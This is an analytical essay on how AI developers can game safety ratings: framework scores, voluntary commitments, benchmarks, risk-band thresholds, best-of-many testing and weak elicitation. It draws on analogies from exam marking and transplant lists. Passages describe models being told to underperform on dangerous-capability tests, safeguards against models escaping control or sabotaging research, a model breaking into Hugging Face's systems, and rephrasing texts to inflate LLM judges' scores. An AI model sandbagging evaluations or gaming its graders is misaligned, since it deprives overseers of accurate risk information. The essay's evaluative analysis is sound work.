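SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024 and gave xAI 0 out of 5. Campos told Chow (2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*) that xAI got this score because it had published almost nothing about risk management. Campos hoped that xAI would publish something within six months so that SaferAI could update the grade.

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, and by July its score had risen from 0% to 18%. Meta, which also published its framework in February, rose from 14% to 22%. TIME reported these as the largest improvements, but SaferAI also said that its method had become more detailed, which explained some of the differences. Nobody can tell from the published scores how much.

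Both companies had a new document for SaferAI to read, but it is unknown whether their practices changed. Writing a framework can force a company to decide who may stop a release, which would be a real improvement. But xAI's score would have risen even if it had only described what it was already doing. The ratings also probably didn't prompt either document, because both companies had promised to publish a framework at the Seoul summit in May 2024, months before SaferAI rated anyone.

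Later revisions are better evidence about whether developers write their frameworks to score well. xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs in August and September 2025, while SaferAI's researchers were still working on their longer study. Both companies made changes that lost them points. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places. It also dropped some thresholds from its draft and a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. xAI scored 16% in the longer study.

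Google DeepMind's old framework said that a model's safety case (the structured argument that it is safe enough) "will be updated" in light of further testing. The new one says only that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". Keeping the names would have taken no effort and preserved some marks.

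A company trying to maximise its SaferAI score wouldn't have made these edits. Both companies may have cared more about keeping their options open or about their legal exposure. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have simplified the public text while their internal practice stayed the same or improved. Either way, this rubric doesn't seem to have had much influence on what they wrote. No company has come close to the 54% available by copying, which also suggests that the rubric has little influence, but only weakly, since several companies wrote their frameworks before SaferAI's detailed marks came out.

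A new document also seems to count for less in a broader assessment. The *AI Safety Index* gave xAI a D in July 2025 and another in December, even though the company had by then published what Euronews (2025) called its first structured safety framework. The index's reviewers thought the framework was narrow and lacked clear triggers for safeguards. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. These moves reflect dozens of indicators, so the frameworks alone can't explain them. But the reviewers did judge the quality of xAI's text, so a developer gains less by adding a weak document.

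### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tries to score companies on their conduct rather than their promises. In 2023, the White House got leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights (the files that would let a thief run the model) and reporting publicly on safety. Sixteen companies eventually signed up. The researchers split the commitments, in their original wording, into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had met them.

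The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues counted only information that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, so a company that does the right thing but keeps quiet gets a 0, the same as one that does nothing. Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about security, since a detailed description of their defences might help an attacker. They also hadn't promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. The researchers still think it fair to judge the companies on their disclosures, given how publicly they made the commitments, and expect that most could reveal more without harming their security or business.

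The yes-or-no format also means that a high score doesn't show how much a company does. On the indicator for advancing AI safety research, for example, a company with a small programme that meets the test gets the same point as one with hundreds of researchers. A developer trying to maximise its score would therefore do the minimum on every indicator and publish a page about each.

The study scored the companies only once, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and companies that signed early also tended to score higher. Signing may have led them to do more, but it is at least as likely that companies with large safety teams were more willing to sign and had more to report. Telling these explanations apart would have required scoring the same companies before they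 signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment after six months, partly to show what they changed because of it.

### Benchmarks that reward a stronger model

Developers can also fill a safety report with benchmark results, which look harder to fake than promises. But a good result on a safety benchmark may only mean that the model is more capable in general, as Richard Ren and colleagues argued in the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They combined models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general capability, then checked how strongly safety benchmark results correlated with it.

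Scores on many safety benchmarks, including popular tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, closely followed models' capability. A developer could raise these scores just by training a larger model, and present the increase as progress on safety. Scores on other benchmarks, such as one on harmful behaviour in text adventure games, didn't follow capability in this way. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models looked more dangerous.

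The models in that study are now old, and the correlations may differ for current ones. The problem remains for any grade that includes a safety benchmark. The *AI Safety Index* still uses one from Stanford, and if results on it rise with general capability, a developer gets some safety credit for work it would have done anyway. The tests that decide a model's risk band mostly measure dangerous capabilities instead, so a stronger model gets a worse result, and a developer that wants to game the test has to make its model look weaker.

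### When a machine does the grading

So far, people have done the grading. SaferAI's researchers read over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions. As laws like SB 53 lead to more safety reports, assessors will be tempted to give this work to a language model, and developers can use language models to rewrite their reports to score well with that model.

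*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how robust automated graders are to such rewriting. The researchers used seven collections of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Each grader compared a text with a reference, such as another review of the same paper. The researchers then altered the texts without adding relevant information, for example by having a language model rephrase them, adding filler sentences or making every claim more extreme.

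Language models used directly as judges agreed best with human ratings but were also easy to manipulate. For each of the four judges, the alterations significantly raised scores in 18 to 26 of 30 tests. For two of them, rephrasing alone did so on all seven collections. An assessor who had checked only that the judge agreed with human experts on ordinary texts would have missed this weakness.

The judges also gave high scores to fluent texts written from very little information, which Xu and colleagues had produced as examples of shallow work that should lose marks. On one set of medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated such answers more than one standard deviation above the originals. Some of these answers may have been better than the originals, since a recent model wrote them.

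Another experiment had less dramatic results. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two AI models rewrite 120 machine-learning papers in different styles without changing the scientific content, then had five AI models review them. Emphasising favourable comparisons in the results more strongly raised the overall score by an average of 0.29 points, and emphasising them less lowered it by 0.30. For scale, the papers' average ratings from human reviewers ranged from about 1 to 8.5. More sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference.

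The gains were also unreliable. Rewriting tended to raise low scores and reduce high ones, and rewriting a paper repeatedly brought smaller and smaller gains. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to style, so an assessor can't solve the problem by asking for tougher marking.

Xu and colleagues found a design that held up better. It rewards a text for sharing information with its own reference and subtracts what it shares with an unrelated one. In simplified form,

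score = T(x, y) − T(x, y⁻),

where x is the text, y is a reference on the same subject, y⁻ is a reference on a different subject, and T is the share of a reference's claims that the text supports.

Suppose a safety report supports 6 of the 10 claims in an outside evaluator's report on the same model, and 2 of 10 in a report on another model. Its score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the developer adds vague assurances that support one more claim in each, the score is still 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. To raise the score, the developer has to add something specific to its own model.

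In theory, rewriting a text can't increase the information it shares with a reference unless the writer has learned something new about the subject. In practice, a language model has to estimate the shared information. If its average error is at most ε for every version of the text, rewriting can raise the average score by at most 2ε. This condition is hard to meet because it must also hold for strange, manipulated texts.

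None of the 30 manipulation tests significantly raised the scores under this design, which also missed only 3 of the 37 cases in which the researchers had made texts worse. A simpler version, which compared whole texts instead of separate claims, also resisted every manipulation but missed 15 of the 37. The protection came from the design, since manipulation succeeded in 20 of 30 tests when the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the texts directly. However, the claim-by-claim version agreed less with human ratings. On the summaries, its correlation with them was 0.21, compared with 0.48 for the best direct judge.

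These tests used a fixed list of tricks, and a developer with money at stake would look for new ones. Safety reports would also need a suitable reference. An independent evaluation of the same model could serve if the developer hadn't read it before writing its own report. Otherwise, the developer could copy the evaluator's claims. A safety framework is harder to grade this way because it consists largely of promises about what the company will do, and an outsider can't write an independent account of those actions until the company has taken them.

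## Moving across a band, or moving the band

Adding a paragraph to a safety framework raises its SaferAI score by about the same number of points whether the company's score is high or low. Letter grades and risk levels change only when a result crosses from one band to the next, so a tiny gain can matter more than a much larger one, and the incentive to game is strongest near the edge of a band. A developer that sets its own risk levels can also move the boundaries between them.

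### Two hundredths of a point

In the Summer 2026 *AI Safety Index*, OpenAI scored 2.28, 0.02 short of a C+, and Anthropic scored 2.66, 0.04 short of a B-. Google DeepMind scored 2.01 and could have gained 0.28 and still received a C.

The overall score is the average of six domain scores, so OpenAI needed 0.12 more in a single domain, less than half the gap between a C and a C+. Google DeepMind needed 1.74 more in a single domain, about the gap between a C and an A-.

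A few reviewers could have changed these grades. The Future of Life Institute doesn't say how many of its seven reviewers graded each domain. If all seven had graded all six domains, each company would have received 42 grades. A reviewer who raised one grade by one step, say from a C to a C+, would have added 0.3/42, or about 0.007, to the overall score. With four reviewers per domain, and so 24 grades, the same step would have added 0.0125.

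| Company | Score | Nearest boundary | One-step changes needed with 7 reviewers per domain | With 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.02 below a C+ | 3 up | 2 up |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 0.04 below a B- | 6 up | 4 up |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.01 above a C- | 2 down | 1 down |
| Meta | 1.32 | 0.02 above a D | 3 down | 2 down |

For the last two companies, the boundary is the bottom of their current grade. The numbers are approximate because the published scores are rounded and some grade steps, such as C+ to B-, are worth 0.4.

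The published results fit a rule that rounds each company's score down to the next grade. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade instead, six of the nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would get a higher grade from the same reviewer scores.

A developer this close to a boundary can cross it without making any difficult improvements. If reviewers weighed all the indicators in a domain equally, raising one of the ten Information Sharing indicators from a D to a B would add about 0.03, enough to give OpenAI a C+. The developer can choose whichever indicator is easiest to improve, even if it has little to do with safety.

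### How to measure bunching

Bunching leaves too few results just below a threshold and too many at or just above it. To measure it, researchers use results further from the threshold, where nobody has a reason to cheat, to estimate how many there should be close to it.

Suppose several thousand people take a test with a pass mark of 65. Away from the pass mark, the number of people at each score rises steadily: 96 people score 58, 98 score 59, 112 score 66 and 114 score 67. A straight line through these numbers predicts 520 people with scores from 60 to 64, and 110 with a score of 65. But only 290 people score from 60 to 64, and 320 score 65.

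This leaves 230 people missing below the pass mark and 210 extra people on it. The two estimates differ a little because of chance, and their average is 220. So about 42% of the people who should have just failed (220 of 520) seem to have been moved up.

This method can't identify which of the 320 people really earned a 65. It also assumes that honest results would form a smooth curve, and it needs many results. The *AI Safety Index* has only nine. Three of them are no more than 0.05 below a boundary, and two are no more than 0.05 above one. Successful gaming would produce the opposite pattern, but with so few companies the difference could easily be chance.

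### Exam scores in New York

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, used this method on the Regents exams, which students in New York State have to pass to finish high school. They had 1.6 million results from about 515,000 New York City students, covering the 2003–04 to 2009–10 school years. The main pass mark was 65 out of 100, and 55 was enough for a lower diploma that the state was phasing out. Teachers at each student's own school marked the exams.

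Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers pushed 5.7% of all results over one of these marks, and 43.9% of the results that would otherwise have fallen just short.

Innocent explanations for the pattern are weak. Students couldn't aim for exactly 65, because only the markers had the charts for converting raw points into final scores. Students who retook the exam until they passed couldn't have caused the pile-up either, because the researchers counted only each student's first attempt.

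Two reforms strengthen the evidence. Until 2011, schools had to re-mark maths and science exams that scored from 60 to 64. When the state told schools to stop re-marking exams just below the pass marks, manipulation fell by about 80%. The manipulation disappeared the next year, when teachers from other schools took over the marking.

The re-marking rule was meant to make scores more accurate, but it would have raised them even if every marker was honest, because markers corrected unlucky results just below the line and left lucky ones just above it. An AI developer would create a similar bias if it double-checked its tests only when a model landed in a higher risk band.

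The teachers don't seem to have acted mainly for their own benefit. Manipulation varied widely between schools, but school ratings, performance pay and graduation rules didn't explain the differences. Dee and colleagues conclude that altruism was an important motive, since teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. Staff at an AI company who sincerely believe their model is safe might likewise give it the benefit of the doubt in a borderline case.

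The inflated scores helped some students and harmed others, raising the chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points but reducing the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 9.8 points. The researchers think that some students moved on without learning basics they might have learned by failing and retaking the course. Lowering a model's risk band can also both help and harm, because a "High" rating delays a model but brings the safeguards that a dangerous model needs.

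### Transplant waiting lists

Hospitals can also move patients into a better band. Until March 2002, American patients in intensive care went ahead of all others waiting for a liver transplant, regardless of how sick each patient was. The new rule ignored intensive care and ranked patients by a score based on three blood tests, which are much harder to manipulate.

Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* compares the 5,221 transplants in the year before the change with the 5,368 in the year after. The share of transplant patients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%. Yet the average patient was slightly sicker than before, so better health can't explain the fall.

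| | Share from intensive care before | After | Average severity score of those in intensive care before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with one transplant centre | 13.8% | 10.4% | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% | 26.0 | 31.3 |

The change was largest where centres competed for the same livers. Before the reform, centres in those areas used intensive care more and admitted healthier patients to it. Snyder also recounts newspaper reports that some patients supposedly in intensive care at the University of Illinois spent weekends at home, and that one was having dinner at a restaurant when a liver became available. The university's programme was later fined $2 million.

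Snyder found no evidence that the sickest patients lost out. Competing centres seem to have moved their own sickest patients into intensive care, so the order of the list hardly changed. Much as in Ball's model, where everyone inflates their score equally, the centres wasted intensive care, but any centre that stopped alone would have been at a disadvantage.

The German liver scandal did more harm, because organ donation fell afterwards, which could hurt even patients whose doctors had never manipulated anything.

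Heart allocation has a similar problem. A white paper by the US transplant network, OPTN/UNOS (2018), discusses the ethics of giving patients medically unnecessary treatments that raise their priority. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that doctors can still game the priority tiers through the devices they choose for their patients. This is hard to prevent completely, because a device that one patient needs may be unnecessary for another.

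People can also manipulate the rules themselves. In *Stealing Organs?*, McMichael (2022) argues that supporters of sharing organs more widely across the US used manipulated evidence to justify changing the allocation rules. The article is partly political advocacy, since McMichael wants Congress to give local patients priority by law. But the gaming it describes differs from the intensive care cases, because a new rule can change who gets an organ without anyone altering a patient's record.

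### When developers set the threshold

Unlike a single hospital, which can't rewrite the national rules for transplants, an AI developer can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes. It can therefore move the threshold instead of changing the result.

xAI, for example, dropped a set of danger thresholds that had been in its draft framework. By the time the final version came out in August 2025, Grok 4, its next major model after the draft, had exceeded them. In xAI's defence, the company had called the first document a draft, and the old thresholds may have been poor indicators of real danger. But a year later, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI still had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. The case is consistent with gaming, but xAI's reasons are unknown.

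In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its ASL-3 band without changing the band's threshold. The band covers models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to systems that handle the model's weights. Anthropic then applied the band to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, saying that it hadn't established whether the model had crossed the threshold.

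So Anthropic made the band easier to comply with just before using it for the first time. It may have done this to avoid delaying the release. It may also have realised, when putting the standard into practice, that it couldn't yet stop such insiders, and thought it better to admit this than to make a false promise. Both explanations may be true. Anthropic deserves credit for using the stricter band without proof, but the band offered less protection than it had two weeks earlier.

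The most important change is to developers' pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse its change, which came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

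Some companies now make their commitments depend on what competitors do. The news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the adjustment doesn't increase the overall risk. The argument for such clauses is that if a careful company stops alone, it may only let a careless one take the lead. That could well be true, and a company that believed it would have a good reason to change its policy even if it cared only about safety.

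Almost any developer can point to a less careful rival. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the overall risk would increase. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The institute notes that neither the trigger for such a pause nor the conditions for ending it are defined. Requiring a joint, verifiable stop could be a sincere attempt to solve a problem that companies can't solve individually, but it also means that no company has to do anything yet.

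### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer may not have to rewrite a threshold if the old wording is loose enough. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as "High" for cybersecurity. This raised the question of whether the rating also required safeguards against the model itself sabotaging research or escaping OpenAI's control.

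The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reproduces the relevant table from the Preparedness Framework. One column lists what OpenAI must do for a "High" model, including safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. It has no exception for less autonomous models. Another column describes the risk that such a model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

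The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by using the model without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. If so, OpenAI may also have broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in its tests. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous.

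The critics' reading is more natural, because the condition appears only in the explanation, not in the list of requirements. But if the safeguards exist to prevent a danger that arises only with long-range autonomy, it makes some sense to require them only for models that have it, as OpenAI reads the requirements.

But OpenAI had no good way to test for that condition. In its 2025 revision of the framework, it had made long-range autonomy a "research category", which meant it was still working out the threats and the tests. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it lacked robust tests and thresholds for this ability and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. So on its own reading, the safeguards depended on a threshold that OpenAI had not yet set.

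The other evidence on the model's autonomy was mixed. The same system card reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cybersecurity tasks for tens of hours. But *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that the model consistently failed to keep its reasoning coherent across the stages of a complex attack.

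OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model and said the results suggested that the model had a low tendency to misbehave. But it admitted that this monitoring worked after the fact and wouldn't have met its own standard for internal use. It is therefore fairly clear that the full safeguards weren't in place, but whether they were required is still disputed. California's Attorney General wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

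In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the laws in California and Europe. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. The two documents could make it easier to see which promises are legal duties. They could also help OpenAI argue that breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework doesn't break the law, though it is unclear whether a court would accept this.

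### Choosing the higher band

The same release also provides some of the best evidence that developers don't always try to stay in a lower band. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. It did so because the model had passed all three warning tests and OpenAI couldn't rule out the capability.

OpenAI could easily have argued for the lower rating. It considered good results on all three tests necessary for "High" but not sufficient. On two of them, the new model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It improved most on simulated attacks against computer networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for the older model. The new model completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's test of longer, multi-stage attacks. Irregular thought the model was broadly similar to its predecessors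 and called the "High" rating a conservative choice.

A "High" rating burdens a developer, but it also advertises how capable the model is. And OpenAI's reading of the disputed clause made the rating less burdensome than the critics' reading would have. Still, the rating came with restrictions on users and extra monitoring, and OpenAI could have avoided both by waiting for proof.

Astra's "Critical" rating, the highest in OpenAI's framework, had greater consequences for the company. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August 2026 only that the company couldn't rule out this level. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold and had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

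OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of the burdens of reaching the threshold. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, held back its largest planned training run for longer, and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered. The threshold wasn't the only reason for these measures, because another OpenAI model had just broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI might have paused after that incident even without a framework. But it could have responded to the incident without calling Astra "Critical", and it accepted the label anyway.

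### Revising thresholds for good reasons

The first thresholds are likely to be wrong, because developers wrote them before they had models with the relevant abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Most of the framework dates from 2023. A developer that refused to change its framework would have to keep using tests that had become too easy and ignore dangers that it hadn't thought of.

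Revisions can also be stricter. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI isolated risky computing work more tightly and began monitoring more of its training. In November it published measures for research, internal use and public release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The measures include training models without internet access and being able to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

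Some revisions are harder to classify because they can look stricter or looser depending on which change is considered. In 2025, OpenAI cut its risk levels to two, "High" and "Critical", and tied each to specific commitments. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also promised to publish reports on how well its safeguards work. But the same revision removed persuasion from the framework, leaving OpenAI to handle that risk through its other policies.

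The timing of a change to a threshold is probably the best clue to its purpose. If a developer revises a threshold before testing a model, it can't be reacting to that model's result. If it discovers after testing that the threshold was badly designed, it can apply the old threshold to the current model and the new one to later models. If the old threshold is clearly unreasonable, the developer could at least publish the model's band under both thresholds and explain why it prefers the new one.

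By this standard, xAI's change looks bad because it removed the thresholds after a model had exceeded them. OpenAI's explanation of the disputed cybersecurity clause came in the system card for the model it affected. OpenAI did better with Astra, which it judged against the existing definition of "Critical" even though it had already announced that it was rewriting the framework.

Astra also shows why a fixed threshold isn't enough. OpenAI's framework hadn't yet specified the safeguards for a "Critical" model when Astra arrived, so the company had to develop them while preparing the model for release, and then decided for itself that they were good enough. The threshold didn't move, but nobody outside the company could have known in advance what crossing it would require.

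The direction of the changes is also evidence, though weaker. If honest revisions were equally likely to make a rule stricter or looser, the chance of five looser ones in a row would be 1 in 32. But the first thresholds may have been too cautious, in which case honest developers would loosen most of them. The four weakened pause pledges also aren't independent evidence, since the companies compete and may all have reacted to the same pressure.

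A revised threshold is easier to trust if outsiders can check the developer's stated reason for it. Suppose a developer raises its threshold for biological weapons, saying that the old benchmark made models look more dangerous than they were. Outsiders could test this by having people without biological training try laboratory work with and without a model's help, but they can't run a similar test to find out what a developer meant by an ambiguous sentence. A developer that wants others to trust its revisions should therefore settle the meaning of its thresholds before a model gets close to them.

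### Staying below the legal limits

Developers would find it harder to move legal thresholds, but they might try to stay below them. California and New York set theirs at 10^26 computing operations for training a model and, for the heaviest duties, $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

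Most companies have little reason to keep their revenue below the limit. A developer heading for $520 million would have to turn away $20 million in sales to escape the heavier duties, and writing a safety framework probably costs much less than the profit on those sales. Splitting the company in two wouldn't help in California, because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies together.

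The limit on computing power is a more plausible target. A developer planning to use slightly more than 10^26 operations could shorten training a little, lose only a little performance, and avoid the law entirely. California's law makes this harder by also counting the computing used to refine a model after its initial training. But a developer might still get similar capabilities from less computing by using better data or more efficient methods, and the resulting model could be just as dangerous while escaping the safety duties.

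There is no good evidence so far that developers are deliberately staying below these limits. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations wouldn't prove much, because a smaller developer may have run out of money. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of that size costs about $140 million. The leading developers' revenues are far above $500 million, and they have strong commercial reasons to train larger models. To study bunching, researchers would need to know how much computing many different models used, which developers often keep secret.

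## Choosing the tests, the evaluators and the results to show

A developer can also get a better result without changing a threshold or writing anything false. It can run a test several times and publish only the best score, set up a test so that a dangerous model does badly, or pick a lenient evaluator. SB 53 penalises materially false statements, so these choices are probably harder to punish than a lie.

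### The best of many tries

Every test result depends partly on luck, so a developer that tests the same model twice will usually get two slightly different scores. Let σ be the standard deviation of that luck, a measure of how far a single score typically is from the model's true quality. The higher of the two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. If the luck follows a bell curve, the average gap is 1.13σ, so a developer that publishes only the higher score overstates the model's quality by about 0.56σ on average.

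For more tries, if each score has a chance F of falling below some level, then N independent scores all fall below it with a chance of F^N. With 27 tries, this chance is one half when F is about 0.975, which on a bell curve corresponds to a level 1.95σ above the average. The best of 27 scores therefore has an even chance of being at least 1.95σ too high, and on average it is about 2σ too high.

| Number of tries | Average overstatement if only the best counts |
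|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 27 | 2.00σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |

A developer gains more than twice as much from the first ten tries as from the next forty, so a cap on tries has to be very low to help much.

A developer usually tests variants that differ a little in quality, so the best score is partly deserved. If the variants' true quality varies as much as luck does, half of the winner's lead over the average variant is due to luck. A developer that only wants to release its best model will therefore publish an inflated score without meaning to.

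### Meta's 27 variants

Chatbot Arena is a popular public ranking of language models. Users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let some companies test many variants in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred.

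The researchers analysed data on 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private variants, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025. They traced 27 variants to Meta, all from shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that interpret images. Academic labs had none, and the researchers suspect only some developers knew private testing was possible.

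Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they estimated the gain from private testing in two other ways. One was a simulation, for which the paper gives two figures that are hard to reconcile. In one place, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50.

The other was a live experiment. The researchers entered two identical copies of a small model, which got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, σ is about 11 points, and chance could easily produce a 17-point gap between identical models. The best of 27 identical copies would then gain about 22 points from luck. Larger gains, like those in the simulation, probably require variants that users like to different degrees. When the researchers entered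 two different versions of a larger model, the ratings were 38 points apart, with nine models in between.

Private testing also lets a developer collect more of the questions that users ask and train its models on them, which is closer to teaching to the test than to picking a lucky score. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

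The organisers replied that any developer could submit models, and that one company submitting more than another didn't make the ranking unfair. They also defended keeping the scores of unreleased models private, since the public couldn't try those models. But they agreed to revise how they choose models to pair. They had already tightened their rules in April 2025, after Meta earned a high rank with a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked far lower. Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants, and its announcement had described the ranked version as experimental.

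Singh and colleagues acknowledge that testing several candidates before a release is also ordinary product development. Most of the lead researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models in the ranking. They disclose this, and also that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was getting few contests. The evidence shows that Meta had the opportunity to pick a lucky score. How much it gained is unknown, so the case is consistent with gaming but doesn't demonstrate it.

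Arena measures which answers people prefer, so none of this shows that a developer has picked its safety scores in the same way, but the same arithmetic applies to any noisy score. The effect matters most when the developer runs the test itself and nobody else knows how many times. If an outside body tests the released model again, the lucky part of the original score disappears on average. The *AI Safety Index* is partly protected in this way, because several of its benchmark results come from outside bodies. The Future of Life Institute uses Arena rankings to help decide which companies to grade, but a high rank only brings a company more scrutiny.

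### When a low score is the favourable one

A developer that wants a lower risk band has a reason to report the lowest of many scores on a test of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a test consists of 100 questions about making pathogens, drawn each time from a large pool, and the "High" band begins at 45 correct answers. A model that can answer half of the pool will score below 45 in about 14% of tests. If the developer runs ten tests and reports only the lowest score, there is a 77% chance that the reported score will be below the "High" band.

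A developer doesn't have to rely on luck, because it also decides how hard to try. Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model to show its full capability. One simple form of it is to give the model more attempts. If a model has a chance p of completing a task in one attempt, its chance of completing it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 40% in ten attempts and 92% in fifty. A one-attempt test therefore greatly understates how capable the model is in the hands of a criminal who can recognise a success and keep trying.

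But a model could also score 5% by always completing the same 5% of the tasks and never completing the rest, in which case more attempts wouldn't help. A reader can tell these two cases apart only if the developer publishes results for each task, or at least for different numbers of attempts.

| Choice | How it makes the danger look smaller | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Few attempts | The model fails at tasks it could do on a later attempt | Number of attempts and how they count towards the score |
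| Safeguards left on | The model refuses, which looks like inability | Whether testers had a version without filters or refusal training |
| Few tools or little time | The model can't run code or finish long tasks | Tools, time limits and computing budget |
| An early version | Later training may add dangerous abilities | How the tested version differs from the released one |
| Easy tests of safeguards | The filters stop clumsy attacks and look robust | The attackers' skill and how long they had |
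| Gaps in coverage | Nobody gets a bad result on a test that nobody ran | Which dangers the developer didn't test for |

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised xAI for publishing no data on whether its models can carry out AI research. The institute's indicator for elicitation covers how openly a developer describes its methods, so a developer could get credit for a clear account of a weak test. Such an account does at least let readers discount the result.

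Small choices in test design also matter. In November 2026, Anthropic warned that results can change with the order of the answers or a switch from multiple-choice to open questions, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. It also warned against relying on refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on this measure but fail people in a crisis. Anthropic recommended that developers document their test settings so that others can reproduce the results.

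The most extreme form of weak elicitation would be to tell the model to fail. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledges that people could instruct a model to underperform on dangerous-capability tests. There is no good evidence that any developer has done this. Outsiders would have trouble ruling it out from a score alone, because a model told to fail can give the same wrong answers as a model that lacks the ability.

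Weak tests also have innocent causes. Good elicitation takes skilled people and a lot of computing power, and the final version of a model may exist for only a short time before release. Developers sometimes admit the problem. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions strategically, but described the test as "under-elicited", to a degree that undermined its confidence in the result. A developer that wanted a favourable result could have published the number without the warning.

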